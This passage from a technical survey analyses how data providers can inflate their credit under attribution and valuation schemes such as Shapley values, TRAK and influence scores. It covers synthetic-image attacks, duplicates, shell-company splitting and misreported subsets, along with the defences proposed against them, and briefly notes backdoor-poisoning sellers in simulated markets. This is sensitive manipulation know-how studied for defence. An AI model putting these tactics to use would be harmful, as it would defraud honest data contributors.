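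Some systems encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their average. Each participant then has to compute its own leave-one-out score, and could lie about it. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that uses only the other participants' evaluations. This protects against false reports but not against a doctored update. When everyone reports honestly, the score ranks participants in the same order as the paper's self-evaluated alternative, so an update that looks more useful still raises its sender's rank.

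### Synthetic examples of missing classes

Gao and colleagues designed an attack that exploits gaps in the participants' data. Suppose a participant has photographs of cats and dogs but none of ships. It uses an image generator already trained on similar pictures to produce a small batch of synthetic images, which it labels "ship". In each round, it adjusts the generator's input, a list of numbers $z$ called a latent vector, until the synthetic images would change the model in much the same way as the group's training is already changing it. Gao and colleagues call this adjustment latent optimization. The participant then trains on its real and synthetic images together and sends the update.

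The participant looks for the $z$ that minimises

$$1-\cos\big(g(z),g^\dagger\big)+\Big|\,\|g(z)\|-\|g^\dagger\|\,\Big|+\ell(z)$$

Here $g(z)$ is the gradient on the synthetic images, $g^\dagger$ is a reference direction that represents the group's overall progress, and $\ell(z)$ is the model's loss on those images. The cosine term rewards alignment between $g(z)$ and $g^\dagger$, the middle term keeps the gradient's length typical, and the loss term keeps the images recognisable to the model, though they don't have to look realistic to a person.

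Gao and colleagues define the reference direction in two ways. In their threat model, it is the difference between the last two models the server sent out, $w_t-w_{t-1}$, which every participant can compute. In the full algorithm, it is the median of the honest participants' updates in the current round, which an ordinary participant can't see. The algorithm also compares the finished update with those honest updates and corrects it if it stands out. It is unclear which version produced the results. If it was the median, the participant in the experiments had information that an ordinary participant wouldn't have.

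The formula also has a sign problem. Training moves a model against the gradient, so synthetic images whose gradient pointed along $w_t-w_{t-1}$ would undo the previous round's progress. Gao and colleagues presumably meant the negative gradient.

A simplified round shows how a participant can gain credit by adding synthetic data for a class it lacks. Participants A and B have only cats, and C has only ships. Learning cats adds 4 points of accuracy, learning ships adds 6, and one participant's data is enough to teach either class. Shapley's formula gives A and B 2 points each and C 6. Now A adds synthetic ships that teach the class as well as C's real ones do. A and C split the credit for ships, so A gets 5 points, B gets 2 and C gets 3. A's share of the credit has risen from 20% to 50%, but the model is only as accurate as before. Leave-one-out would give A nothing in either case, because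 the other participants have data for the same classes. C's score would fall from 6 to zero.

### Nine settings

Gao and colleagues tested the attack with ten participants, each holding about 3,000 images from some of the classes. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), and trained three networks on each. The attacker was the participant with the lowest federated Shapley value in an honest run.

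| Dataset | Network | Share, honest | Share, attack | Rank, attack | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.0547 | 0.1682 | 2 | 76.75% | 77.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.0001 | 0.0761 | 6 | 70.12% | 77.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.0000 | 0.1160 | 4 | 71.57% | 69.66% |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.0000 | 0.0741 | 6 | 73.11% | 72.23% |
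| FashionMNIST | Wide ResNet | 0.0000 | 0.0891 | 7 | 64.45% | 60.07% |
| FashionMNIST | VGG-16 | 0.0000 | 0.1072 | 5 | 73.19% | 69.62% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.0000 | 0.0933 | 6 | 84.11% | 81.20% |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 0.0000 | 0.0947 | 7 | 75.67% | 77.74% |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 0.0000 | 0.1256 | 6 | 83.52% | 81.13% |

An equal division would give each participant a share of 0.1. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack tripled the attacker's share and moved the attacker from last place to second, but this was its best finish in the nine settings. The attacker reached the upper half of the ranking in only three settings, although Gao and colleagues write that the attack moves the participant there. In the other six, it finished sixth or seventh, which was still a clear gain over last place. Flipping labels, adding random noise and free-riding on the others' work never raised the share above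 0.0802.

Raw Shapley values can be negative, so Gao and colleagues calculate the shares by subtracting the lowest value from every participant's and rescaling the results to sum to one. The participant with the lowest value therefore gets a share of zero however much it contributed, which explains most of the zeros in the table. It doesn't explain how a participant in last place could have a share of 0.0547, unless that figure averages several runs.

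The rescaling can also make honest participants appear to lose credit. If three participants have raw values of 1, 2 and 3, their shares are 0, ⅓ and ⅔. If the first raises its value to 2.5, the shares become ⅓, 0 and ⅔. The second participant loses its whole share although its raw value hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues report that the attack redistributes credit among the honest participants, and some of that redistribution may come from the rescaling.

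The attacker also gained in groups of 7, 12 and 15 participants, and in one setting where leave-one-out replaced the Shapley value. Its share kept rising as it strengthened the attack to four times the standard level.

When Gao and colleagues varied the attacker's starting rank, high-ranking attackers benefited less than others, and their shares stayed about the same or fell slightly. Their data may already cover most classes well, leaving few gaps for synthetic images to fill.

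### The Shadow and Outlier Attacks with whole updates

Gao and colleagues also adapted the Shadow and Outlier Attacks to federated learning, though they don't explain how. In a separate test, the participant sent an update in the reference direction, scaled to an ordinary length, without using synthetic images. The table gives the resulting shares, with the final rank in brackets.

| Starting rank | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack | Reference direction only | Latent optimization |
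|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1248 (3) | 0.0916 (5) | 0.1243 (2) | 0.1522 (1) |
| 6 | 0.0817 (5) | 0.0664 (7) | 0.0871 (5) | 0.1063 (4) |
| 10 | 0.1129 (6) | 0.0798 (8) | 0.1053 (7) | 0.1547 (4) |

The Shadow Attack helped the participants that started sixth and tenth, while the Outlier Attack helped only the one that started last. Latent optimization beat the Shadow Attack by 0.025 to 0.042. Its shares in the separate test differed from those in the table by at most 0.011, so this advantage is probably real.

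One reason for the difference is that the Outlier Attack enlarges gradients, but a federated Shapley value rises only if the averaged update improves performance. Accuracy was 67% to 69% under the Outlier Attack and 74% to 77% under latent optimization. The comparison doesn't show that federated learning itself resists the older attacks, because the scoring rule changed along with the training method.

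Sending only the reference direction worked about as well as the Shadow Attack. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced an attack based on a similar idea. Instead of training, the participant uses the last few models from the server to predict the group's next update, then submits the prediction as its own work. For a small network on CIFAR-10, this took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for honest training.

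Xu and colleagues tested ACE against five scoring methods, including the federated Shapley value and leave-one-out. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, ACE raised the participant from last of ten to second. Across all their datasets and scoring methods, accuracy never fell more than 1.4 percentage points below that of an honest run. They also tried data augmentation as an attack, in which the participant enlarges its dataset with rotated, scaled and cropped copies of its own images. These copies can't supply the classes the participant lacks, and it remained in last place in the same Tiny ImageNet test.

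### Whether the participant has earned the credit

A participant that submits a prediction of other participants' work has contributed little. This is less clear for Gao and colleagues' attacker, because the attack raised the wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.12% to 77.23%. The image generator was trained on similar images, so it may have added information about classes that the group's data covered poorly. If so, the participant deserves some of its extra credit, even though it obtained the information with little effort.

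With the same network on FashionMNIST, accuracy fell from 64.45% to 60.07%, while the attacker's share rose from zero to 0.0891. Across the nine settings, accuracy rose in three and fell in six. Gao and colleagues say the attack preserves the model's performance within a small tolerance, without saying how small. Their tables give one figure per condition with no measure of spread, so some of these changes may be due to chance. If the 4.4-point fall is real, the attack noticeably damaged the model in that setting.

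A further condition would help separate useful data from manipulation. The participant would add synthetic images of its missing classes without tuning them to resemble the group's progress. If these images gave the same accuracy and the same share of credit as the tuned ones, the attack would be a low-effort way of supplying useful data. If the tuned images earned more credit without making the model more accurate, the extra credit would be unearned and due to the tuning. Both conditions would need many repetitions because the scores are so noisy.

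Pejo and colleagues argue that an attacker who improves the model deserves a higher score. Their attacker knows the scoring rule, the validation set and everyone else's updates, and computes the update that maximises its own score. In a test with census records and five participants, the attacker's approximate Shapley value rose by an average of 236% when the data was evenly divided and 39% when it was not. Because a high score requires good validation performance, they describe this as an attack on the fairness of the rewards, not on the model.

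But this participant has in effect trained on the validation set, which can raise performance there without helping on new data. Checking whether the model improved would require a second validation set that the participant has never seen. The attack needed the whole validation set to succeed, so a server could make it much harder by keeping part of the set secret.

Pejo and colleagues also tried to lower a rival's score, which required only 1% to 3% of the validation set. The attacker lost more credit than the rival did, and repeating the attack over many rounds ruined the model, so it would suit a saboteur better than someone who wants a larger share.

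### Why trimming misses the attacker

Servers can guard against harmful updates by trimming, or discarding the updates that lie furthest from the rest. In three of the nine settings, Gao and colleagues checked how often trimming caught their attacker. They measured precision, the fraction of discarded updates that came from the attacker, and recall, the fraction of the attacker's updates that the server discarded. Both were between 0 and 0.02, whereas picking one of the ten participants at random would give 0.10 for both. Xu and colleagues tested five defences against ACE and also found them worse than guessing.

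A result below chance means trimming discards honest participants' updates more often than the attacker's. The attack is designed to keep the attacker's update close to the others in direction and length, while honest participants with unusual data may send updates that lie further out. If the server also withholds payment for discarded updates, trimming reduces honest participants' income but not the attacker's.

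### Markets in which selection means payment

Song and colleagues simulate markets of this kind, which they call gradient data marketplaces. None operates at scale yet. A buyer requests updates for a task, a broker's filter selects some, and every selected seller gets the same payment. In the standard test, three of ten sellers are malicious. They add a backdoor trigger to half of their data and leave the rest clean, so their updates resemble honest ones.

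Multi-Krum, a filter that discards updates far from their neighbours, selected malicious sellers 58.6% of the time on CIFAR-100 and honest ones only 17.7% of the time. On handwritten characters and hospital discharge records, it never selected a malicious seller but rejected 57% of the honest ones. FLTrust, which compares each update with one computed from the buyer's own data, selected nearly every seller on CIFAR-100. With ten sellers on that dataset, no configuration that Song and colleagues tried achieved both a malicious selection rate of at most 20% and accuracy of at least 40%.

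Under the top-$k$ rule, a provider could gain by making its data unusual to the model, whereas these filters favor updates that look typical. Song and colleagues let a single malicious seller learn from which of its updates earned payment. Against MartFL, a filter that groups similar updates, the seller took 11 to 20 rounds to learn to send unusually regular updates, after which the filter selected it about 60% of the time. Honest sellers who added noise to protect their customers' privacy were selected less often. With the strongest privacy setting, FLTrust's selection rate for them fell from 99.7% to 51.0%.

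Paying sellers in proportion to the weight that the filter gives their updates reduced the problem. With FLTrust, malicious sellers then received 24.6% of the money, less than their 30% share of the population. But this version of the filter still admitted every malicious seller to the market, and raising its threshold enough to exclude them also excluded the honest sellers and left the model no better than guessing.

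Honest sellers may also leave if they go unpaid. Song and colleagues simulated five tasks in a row with MartFL as the filter. When honest sellers quit after two consecutive unpaid rounds, only malicious sellers remained at the end. When they tolerated five, five of the seven honest sellers stayed, and malicious sellers made up 39% of the market. Song and colleagues assume that malicious sellers never leave, even if the filter rarely selects them. This makes honest sellers more likely to disappear from the market than if malicious sellers also had costs to cover.

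## Gaining credit through copies, near-copies and split identities

A provider can try to raise its share by submitting the same photograph several times or by dividing its collection among several accounts, without disguising poor data as good. Whether this works depends on the attribution method and on the rule that turns scores into money.

### Duplicates in the music royalty scheme

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates in a 2024 revision of their royalty proposal for AI music. They took three training sequences of 256 musical events, added between 1 and 100 copies of each, and recalculated the TRAK scores. The scores fell close to zero however many copies they added. They explain this with leave-one-out reasoning, since removing one copy changes little while another remains.

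TRAK never removes anything, so the explanation needs another step. Suppose $z$ appears $c$ times in the training data, and let $M$ be the matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ for all the other examples. Write $a=\phi(v)^\top M^{-1}\phi(z)$ and $h=\phi(z)^\top M^{-1}\phi(z)$. The combined score of the copies is then

$$\frac{c\,a\,(1-p_c)}{1+c\,h}$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct output for $z$. The fraction $c/(1+ch)$ can never exceed $1/h$, while $p_c$ approaches 1 as the model memorises the repeated example, so the total eventually falls. In a large dataset, however, $h$ may be tiny. The first few copies could then almost multiply the total, unless the model memorises them quickly, as it may have done in these tests.

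When a developer pays by rank, a provider can gain by submitting copies even if they lower its total score. Take the earlier one-parameter model with training numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 and validation example 6, and suppose the developer pays for the top $k=2$ places. The training number 10 scores 12 and takes one of them. If its provider submits it twice, the mean moves to 5.2 and each copy scores only 3.84, for a total of 7.68. But the two copies take both paid places, so the provider's share doubles although its total score has fallen by more than a third.

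Deng and colleagues also tested how the amount copied affects the scores. They replaced between 1 and 32 events in one piece with the events at the same position in a highly ranked piece. Even 32 events are only an eighth of a sequence, so a developer who looks only for duplicates of whole pieces could miss such copying.

### Three providers and one copy

Data Shapley rewards exact copies for a different reason. Suppose providers A, B and C have equally useful data that partly overlaps. A model gains 6 points of accuracy from training on any one provider's data, 10 from any two and 12 from all three. By symmetry, each provider's Shapley value is 4.

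Now A submits its data again from a second account. The second copy adds nothing once the first is present, so the total stays at 12. But in each random ordering, A's data earns credit when the first of its copies arrives. With two copies, this tends to happen earlier, when new data is worth more. A's earlier copy comes before B's and C's data in half of the orderings, between them in a third and after both in a sixth, so A's two accounts together receive $6/2+4/3+2/6\approx4.67$.

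| Extra copies | A's total | B and C, each | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 4.67 | 3.67 | 38.9% |
| 2 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 41.7% |
| 9 | 5.64 | 3.18 | 47.0% |

As A adds more copies, its total approaches 6, the value of its data alone. If the providers' data didn't overlap, A would gain nothing by copying, because its data would add the same value wherever it came in the ordering.

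Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study this kind of market, where each addition is worth less as the dataset grows. They call a payment rule replication robust if a provider's copies never earn more in total than its original did. The Shapley value is not replication robust, but leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value are. The Banzhaf value averages an example's contribution equally over all subsets of the other data, rather than over orderings. In the three-provider market, A's Banzhaf total stays at 4 with one extra copy and falls to 3 with two.

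Han and colleagues' definition covers A's payment but not its share of a fixed budget. One extra copy lowers the Banzhaf values of B and C from 4 to 3.5, so if the developer divides a fixed sum in proportion to these values, A's share rises from 33.3% to 36.4%. Leave-one-out avoids this problem because both of A's copies score zero, but it lets a rival reduce B's payment to zero by submitting a copy of B's data.

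Under Shapley's formula, a rival who copies B takes half of B's payment instead. If a fourth provider does this in the same market, it and B receive 2.33 each. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) calls this a copier attack and describes a family of defences that count only orderings in which the original comes before the copy, so the copy always adds zero value.

Such a defence may still let B gain by copying itself. If every ordering of the four datasets with B's original before its copy is equally likely, the original comes first more often than it would without a copy. B gets 4.67 for the original and nothing for the copy, the same total as under Shapley's formula. Placing all original data before any derived data removes the gain, and *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) does this by valuing groups in the order they were produced. In its experiment, one set of duplicates cut the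 originals' allocation under Data Shapley to a half, and a second set cut it to a third of the initial amount. The ordered method gave both sets zero and left the originals' allocation unchanged.

Ordering requires a reliable record of what came from what. A provider who lies about the order can present a copy as the original.

### Shell companies

A provider can gain credit by splitting its dataset, even without copying any of it. Developers often value each provider's dataset as one unit, because this takes far fewer retraining runs than valuing every example. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, show that a provider can exploit this by dividing its data among subsidiaries. They call this a shell company attack.

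For example, suppose performance depends only on the number of training examples, and one, two, three and four examples are worth 8, 12, 14 and 15. Providers A and B have two examples each, so each receives 7.5. If B registers its two examples under separate companies, the developer sees three players. A is equally likely to come first, second or last, adding 12, 6 or 3 respectively, so its value falls to 7. B's companies together receive 8 for the same two examples. If A then splits too, both providers return to 7.5, so each has a reason to split if the other does.

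Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises a provider's expected total when the performance curve has a certain shape. Let $g(s)$ be the average benefit of adding one more example to $s$ random ones. The condition is then

$$g(s)-g(s+1)>g(s+1)-g(s+2)$$

This means the benefit of each extra example shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, as in the sequence 8, 4, 2, 1. Many learning curves have roughly this shape.

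Their alternative, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, is the sum of the individual Shapley values of a provider's examples:

$$\text{FGSV}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

In the example, each of the four data points is worth 3.75 however the providers group them. Lee and colleagues also prove that no other rule meets five conditions: group versions of Shapley's conditions, plus faithfulness, which requires a group's value to stay the same when others regroup their data. The proof can be short. If every example is its own group, Shapley's theorem fixes all the values. If the examples in $S$ are then merged and the others stay separate, the others keep their values by faithfulness. All values must add up to the total, so $S$ gets the remainder, which is the sum of its members' individual values.

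When Lee and colleagues held group A fixed and split group B into more and more parts, A's value fell under the usual group method but not under their method. Estimating every individual value and adding them up is slow and accumulates errors, so their algorithm estimates a group's total directly, largely by comparing the effects of adding a member of the group and adding an outsider. For a group that makes up a fixed fraction of the data, the number of performance evaluations grows only slightly faster than the size of the dataset, instead of roughly with its square. In their experiments, the algorithm was faster and more accurate than summing individual estimates. They also applied it to copyright payments for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

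The faithful value still rewards copying, because each copy is another example with its own Shapley value. In the three-provider market, it gives A the inflated 4.67. If each provider is valued as one unit, copies inside A's dataset earn nothing because they don't improve the dataset's performance, but A can gain by opening more accounts. Under the top-$k$ rule, copies are the main risk, and extra accounts make no difference because places go to examples.

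### Treating copies as one unit

Burnat and Davidson try to deal with copies and extra accounts together, starting with an impossibility result. Suppose A's and B's data are worthless separately and worth 1 together, so each receives ½. If A splits its data between two accounts and all three pieces are necessary, each account receives ⅓ and A's total rises to ⅔. Any mechanism that pays each account its exact Shapley value must make these payments, so no such mechanism can always prevent gains from extra accounts.

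A provider can gain by splitting its data between accounts when the pieces are useful together, whereas copies earn credit because they can substitute for each other. If the model needs all $n$ providers and one splits its data between $k$ accounts, its payment is multiplied by $nk/(n+k-1)$, which is 2.4 for eight providers and three accounts. In a more realistic test with eight providers, the measured multiplier was 1.60, as expected when a model can learn something without every provider.

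Their mechanism, the quotient semivalue, computes Shapley or Banzhaf values for clusters of examples instead of accounts. Software links any two submitted examples that look like copies or whose records show a common source, and all examples connected by a chain of links form one cluster. The developer replaces each cluster with a standard representative, such as a single copy, before computing the values, then divides each cluster's payment among the accounts in it. In the three-provider market, A's original and copy become one unit worth 4.

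Burnat and Davidson prove that a manipulation gains exactly nothing if it leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and doesn't increase the provider's fraction of any cluster's payment. When these conditions fail, the gain is at most the sum of four terms:

- the extra payment that the provider's additional accounts take within a cluster
- the value of copies that escape into clusters of their own
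- the change in the values of the remaining clusters
- the error in estimating the values

The guarantee covers only payments, so a developer who pays by cluster but trains on every submitted file still gives the duplicates extra weight in the final model.

Burnat and Davidson tested the mechanism 50 times on artificial data with eight providers and 60 examples each. A gain of 1 means the manipulation changed nothing.

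| Manipulation | Data Shapley | Clusters based on similarity | Clusters based on true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accounts, no copies | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies on extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies on extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Checking for similarity stopped the copying completely but had no effect on a provider who split different examples among accounts, because no two examples looked alike. To detect this, a developer needs evidence about the accounts themselves, such as shared payment details.

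The image results are less informative because the defence had almost nothing to prevent. Without protection, the gain was only 1.07 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on STL-10, another collection of photographs. This may be because each provider in these tests held a different class. Photographs of cats can't replace photographs of ships, so an early place in the ordering is worth little more than a late one. The unprotected gain was much larger for text, at 1.72 for news articles and 1.90 for film reviews.

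### When the grouping goes wrong

Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between the features that a pretrained network computes for two examples, so a value of 1 means the features point in the same direction. The threshold for linking two examples misses copies if it is too high and merges honest providers' examples if it is too low.

False links between providers did more damage than missing links. When Burnat and Davidson started from perfect groupings and removed 40% of the correct links, the gain from near-copies rose from 0.96 to 1.13. When they instead added 40% of the possible false links, it rose to 2.46, above the 1.71 without any defence.

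Much of this comes from dividing money equally among the accounts in a cluster. On STL-10, a threshold of 0.65 or lower raised the gain from 1.00 to 2.00, so the defence created an incentive to cheat where there had been none. If all four providers fall into one cluster, a provider with three accounts receives three of the six equal payments, or half the money instead of a quarter. With 20% of the possible false links added, dividing the money according to the number of distinct examples each account supplied reduced the near-copy gain from 1.80 to 1.38. This rule also needs a fixed way to decide who owns an example that several accounts submitted.

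No single threshold suited every kind of data. On CIFAR-10, thresholds of 0.90 and above worked. On news articles, the defence worked at thresholds up to 0.90 but failed at 0.95, where the gain was 1.78. The difference arises because Burnat and Davidson made near-copies by adding a little random noise to the features. The image features were about 28 times as long as the text features, so the same noise hardly changed their direction. An image and its near-copy had a similarity of about 0.9998, compared with about 0.92 for text. The image test therefore covered only almost exact copies and did not test whether the same threshold would catch a crop or a rotation.

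Computation time is another obstacle. Clustering saves computation when it reduces many examples to a few units, but in a market where most examples are unique, there are nearly as many clusters as examples. One run with eight providers, each with 100 news articles, took more than two hours.

### Misreporting data during valuation

A provider can also change its data between training and valuation. Computing Shapley values requires retraining on many subsets, and when the data stays with its owners, as in federated learning, the server has to trust them to use the right subset each time. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, study a client who does not use the right subset.

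A client's total Shapley value is a weighted sum of the performances of models trained on each subset of the data. The weight is positive for subsets in which the client's data makes up a larger fraction than in the full dataset, and negative where it makes up a smaller one. To raise its total, the client secretly adds the rest of its data to the positively weighted subsets and poisons its data in the negatively weighted ones. This doesn't harm the final model, which is already trained.

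Zheng and colleagues tested this with three clients who held 11 or 12 blocks of data between them. The attacker's Shapley value rose by 139% when the clients held different apartment listings, by 106% when they held different features of the same bank customers, and by 210% when they held health records that differed in both ways. Leave-one-out values started very small and rose by up to 53,265%. That is a factor of about 530, or less than three orders of magnitude, rather than the four given in the paper's introduction.

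The proposed remedy, Truth-Shapley, calculates a client's total only from models in which each client supplies either all of its data or none. It then divides that total among the client's blocks. Models trained on part of a client's data no longer affect its total, and its payment rises when models trained on all of its data perform better. With Truth-Shapley, the attack gained nothing in any of the tests. The guarantee assumes that the client believes its real dataset gives the best model, so it doesn't cover a client who also wants to sabotage the model. Truth-Shapley also still requires a lot of computation, because the number of retraining runs grows exponentially with the number of clients and blocks.

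Under Truth-Shapley, clients' totals are the same group values that shell companies exploit. Zheng and colleagues instead inflated sums of individual Shapley values, the totals Lee and colleagues propose, by 106% to 210%. A developer who holds the data can retrain on the correct subsets and use these sums to prevent gains from splitting. Unless a federated learning server can verify clients' identities, it has to choose between the sums, which clients can exploit by misreporting, and the group values, which they can exploit by splitting.

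### Crops and rotations submitted as new data

Providers can easily make near-copies through augmentation. When the developer crops a photograph, the credit-back rule sends any credit for the crop to the original. But a provider can crop the photograph first and submit the result as a separate photograph. The developer then has no record of a parent and treats the crop as an original. When the developer later augments the whole dataset, any credit for the crop's augmented copies goes back to the crop.

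If the provider in Wang and colleagues' standard experiment added four crops of each of its 100 photographs, it would supply 4.4% of the images instead of 0.9%. If the crops earned places as often as the originals did, the provider's share would rise almost fivefold. That is about as much as it rose under the Shadow Attack on logistic regression, but the provider would need no imitation models or queries. The gain could be smaller, because a network trained on five versions of a photograph may fit them all closely, which would make the gradient for each one smaller. Xu and colleagues found no benefit from rotated and cropped copies in federated learning, but there the server scored each participant as a whole.

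A provider's crops may help the model, but the developer can easily make the same crops from the original. A crop's fair value is therefore what it adds after the developer has applied its own augmentation, which will usually be close to zero. A second photograph of the same cat from another angle is different, because no crop or rotation of the first would produce it.

A near-copy detector for images should therefore link a photograph to its crops, mirror images, small rotations, shifts and colour changes, and to combinations of these, even when the copies come from different accounts. It also has to link versions with a small adversarial perturbation and recognise a piece of one image pasted into another, the visual equivalent of Deng and colleagues' copied notes. But it must not link photographs of the same landmark, or of two similar frogs, submitted by different honest providers. For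 copies the developer makes, recording which image each copy came from is safer than inferring it from similarity.

The range of workable thresholds may be narrow. Among CIFAR-10 photographs of the same class, a tenth of the pairs had a similarity above 0.81, and Burnat and Davidson estimate that the threshold has to be at least 0.88 to prevent chains of links from merging honest providers. Cropped and rotated copies would have to stay above that level to be caught. A network trained to ignore such changes would give these copies more similar features, but it might do the same for different photographs of the same subject.

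To set the threshold, a developer could apply every transformation it wants to catch to a sample of images, measure how similar the results are to the originals, and compare those scores with the scores between honest providers' photographs. It should then repeat the test with a provider who searches for a crop that scores just below the threshold. If that crop still earns nearly as much as the original, the provider can earn more by submitting as many such crops as it likes.

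## Attribution scores designed to resist manipulation

A perfect filter for copies would not stop the Shadow or Outlier Attacks, because the providers who carry them out submit each photograph only once. A developer could instead change how it computes the scores. Several of the alternatives below are older than the attacks or serve other purposes, such as explaining predictions, and none of the papers proposing them tests them against either attack.

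### Dividing by the size of the effect

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, wanted to explain predictions by showing users the training examples behind them, but influence functions often returned the same few unusual or mislabelled examples for very different inputs. The paper proposed scores called relative influence. In one test, a network guessed the language of a surname. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", influence functions ranked Russian names that the network mistook for Japanese, such as "Nasikan", as the most influential training examples. Relative influence picked out names such as "Gasyukov" and "Haryukov" instead.

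Relative influence limits how much an example may affect the whole model. Suppose the developer may change the weight of a training example $z$ by any amount $\epsilon$, provided that the parameters move no further than $\delta$. The parameters move by $|\epsilon|\,\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\|$, so the limit allows a smaller $\epsilon$ for an example with a stronger pull. Ranking examples by the largest effect they can have on $v$ within the limit gives the first score below. The second comes from limiting the expected squared change in the loss instead:

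$$\frac{\tau_{\text{IF}}(z,v)}{\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\|}\qquad\qquad\frac{\tau_{\text{IF}}(z,v)}{\sqrt{\tau_{\text{IF}}(z,z)}}$$

Renormalised influence, which Hammoudeh and Lowd introduced in 2022, divides by the length of the training gradient:

$$\nabla L(v,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)}{\|\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\|}$$

This takes less computation, because the divisor doesn't involve the Hessian.

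An invented example with two parameters shows how the three divisions change a ranking. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 1 and ¼, so the data constrains the second parameter only loosely. The validation gradient is $(3,1)$. Bold marks the training examples that earn payment if $k=2$.

| Training photograph | Gradient | Ordinary score | Divided by gradient length | Divided by root of self-influence | Divided by parameter change |
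|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | (1, 0) | 3 | **3.00** | **3.00** | **3.00** |
| Altered | (4, −1) | **8** | 1.94 | 1.79 | **1.41** |
| Rare and useful | (1, 2) | **11** | **4.92** | **2.67** | 1.36 |

All three divisions move the altered photograph below the common one, but they can also lower the rare photograph's rank. By the ordinary score, removing the rare photograph would do almost four times as much harm as removing the common one. Dividing by the root of its self-influence drops it to second place. Dividing by the parameter change puts it last, and the altered photograph takes its paid place. The rare photograph affects the loosely constrained parameter, so it moves the model a long way, and these scores penalise that movement whether or not it is useful.

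A score built only from gradients and the Hessian cannot distinguish an altered photograph from a rare, unaltered one if both have the same gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that deep networks can learn rare cases from one or two examples, and they criticise defences that prevent this by limiting each example's influence on the model. Discounted scores do not change the model, but they could discourage providers from collecting rare examples. It is still unknown how much honest providers would lose in a real market.

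On real data, the discounted scores spread credit much more widely. Barshan and colleagues trained logistic regression on MNIST and found the five highest-scoring training digits for each of 10,000 test digits. These 50,000 top-five places included only 4,984 different training digits under ordinary influence, compared with 30,431 when influence was divided by the square root of self-influence. The model gave the correct label an average probability of 0.27 for the first group of training digits and 0.93 for the second. The contrast was similar for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

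They also removed the top-ranked training digit for each of 100 test digits and retrained. Removing the digit ranked highest by ordinary influence raised the loss on the test digit by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0086 for the discounted score. The standard errors are about 0.0025, so the true difference may be small. The combined change in loss across the training set was 13 times smaller with the discounted score. In this test, at least, discounting only slightly reduced the effect on the test digit.

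Hammoudeh and Lowd's evidence comes from detecting harmful data. In a test with 150 handwritten zeros among images of frogs and airplanes, renormalisation increased the area under the precision–recall curve for ranking the zeros by up to 25 times for some estimators. They also found that the first and last layers of a ResNet-9 held 0.04% of the parameters but produced more than half of the gradient's length. Dividing by the total length leaves those two layers dominant, so they recommend normalising each layer separately.

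They report that their detection system also works against an attacker who tries to evade it. This is only weak evidence that scores used for payment would resist manipulation, because the system detects unusually high influence. An attacker evading it has to keep its scores from standing out, whereas someone seeking credit wants them as high as possible.

### What an attacker could still do

In the earlier formula for two-class logistic regression, all three divisions cancel $q_z$, the probability of the wrong label. The Outlier Attack aims to raise $q_z$, so it should be much weaker unless the perturbation happens to turn the gradient in a direction that favors the attacker.

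A Shadow attacker could replace the dot product with cosine similarity, as Geiping et al. did in Witches' Brew. That attack's high success rate suggests that small pixel changes can control a gradient's direction as well as its length.

Discounting also makes copies more profitable. In the earlier formula for the combined TRAK score of $c$ copies, dividing each score by the root of self-influence cancels the memorisation factor and makes the total proportional to

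$$\frac{c\,a}{\sqrt{h\,(1+c\,h)}}$$

For large $c$, this grows with the square root of the number of copies and has no upper limit, whereas the undiscounted total eventually falls.

Normalised gradients have since become common in research on language models. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) analyses LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data that compares gradients by cosine similarity so that long answers don't dominate. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares unit-length gradients with raw ones and with gradients adjusted for the training algorithm. *FrED* (2026) uses renormalised influence as a baseline. Gao and colleagues scored whole participants, so their versions of the Shadow and Outlier Attacks don't show how normalised gradients would perform against them.

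### Correcting the predicted effect

Rubinstein and Hopkins turn the leverage correction from the one-parameter example into a score, which raises the scores of unusual examples instead of discounting them. In logistic regression, an example's share of the Hessian is $w_i x_i x_i^\top$ with $w_i=p_i(1-p_i)$, and a standard formula for the inverse of a slightly changed matrix gives

$$\big(H_{\text{sum}}-w_i x_i x_i^\top\big)^{-1}x_i=\frac{H_{\text{sum}}^{-1}x_i}{1-h_i}$$

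where $h_i$ is the leverage. The gradient of example $i$ is a multiple of $x_i$, so the predicted parameter change grows by the same factor. The rescaled score is therefore

$$\tau_{\text{RIF}}(z_i,v)=\frac{\tau_{\text{IF}}(z_i,v)}{1-h_i}$$

No further matrix inversion is needed. Rubinstein and Hopkins predict the effect of removing several examples by adding up each example's corrected effect on the parameters.

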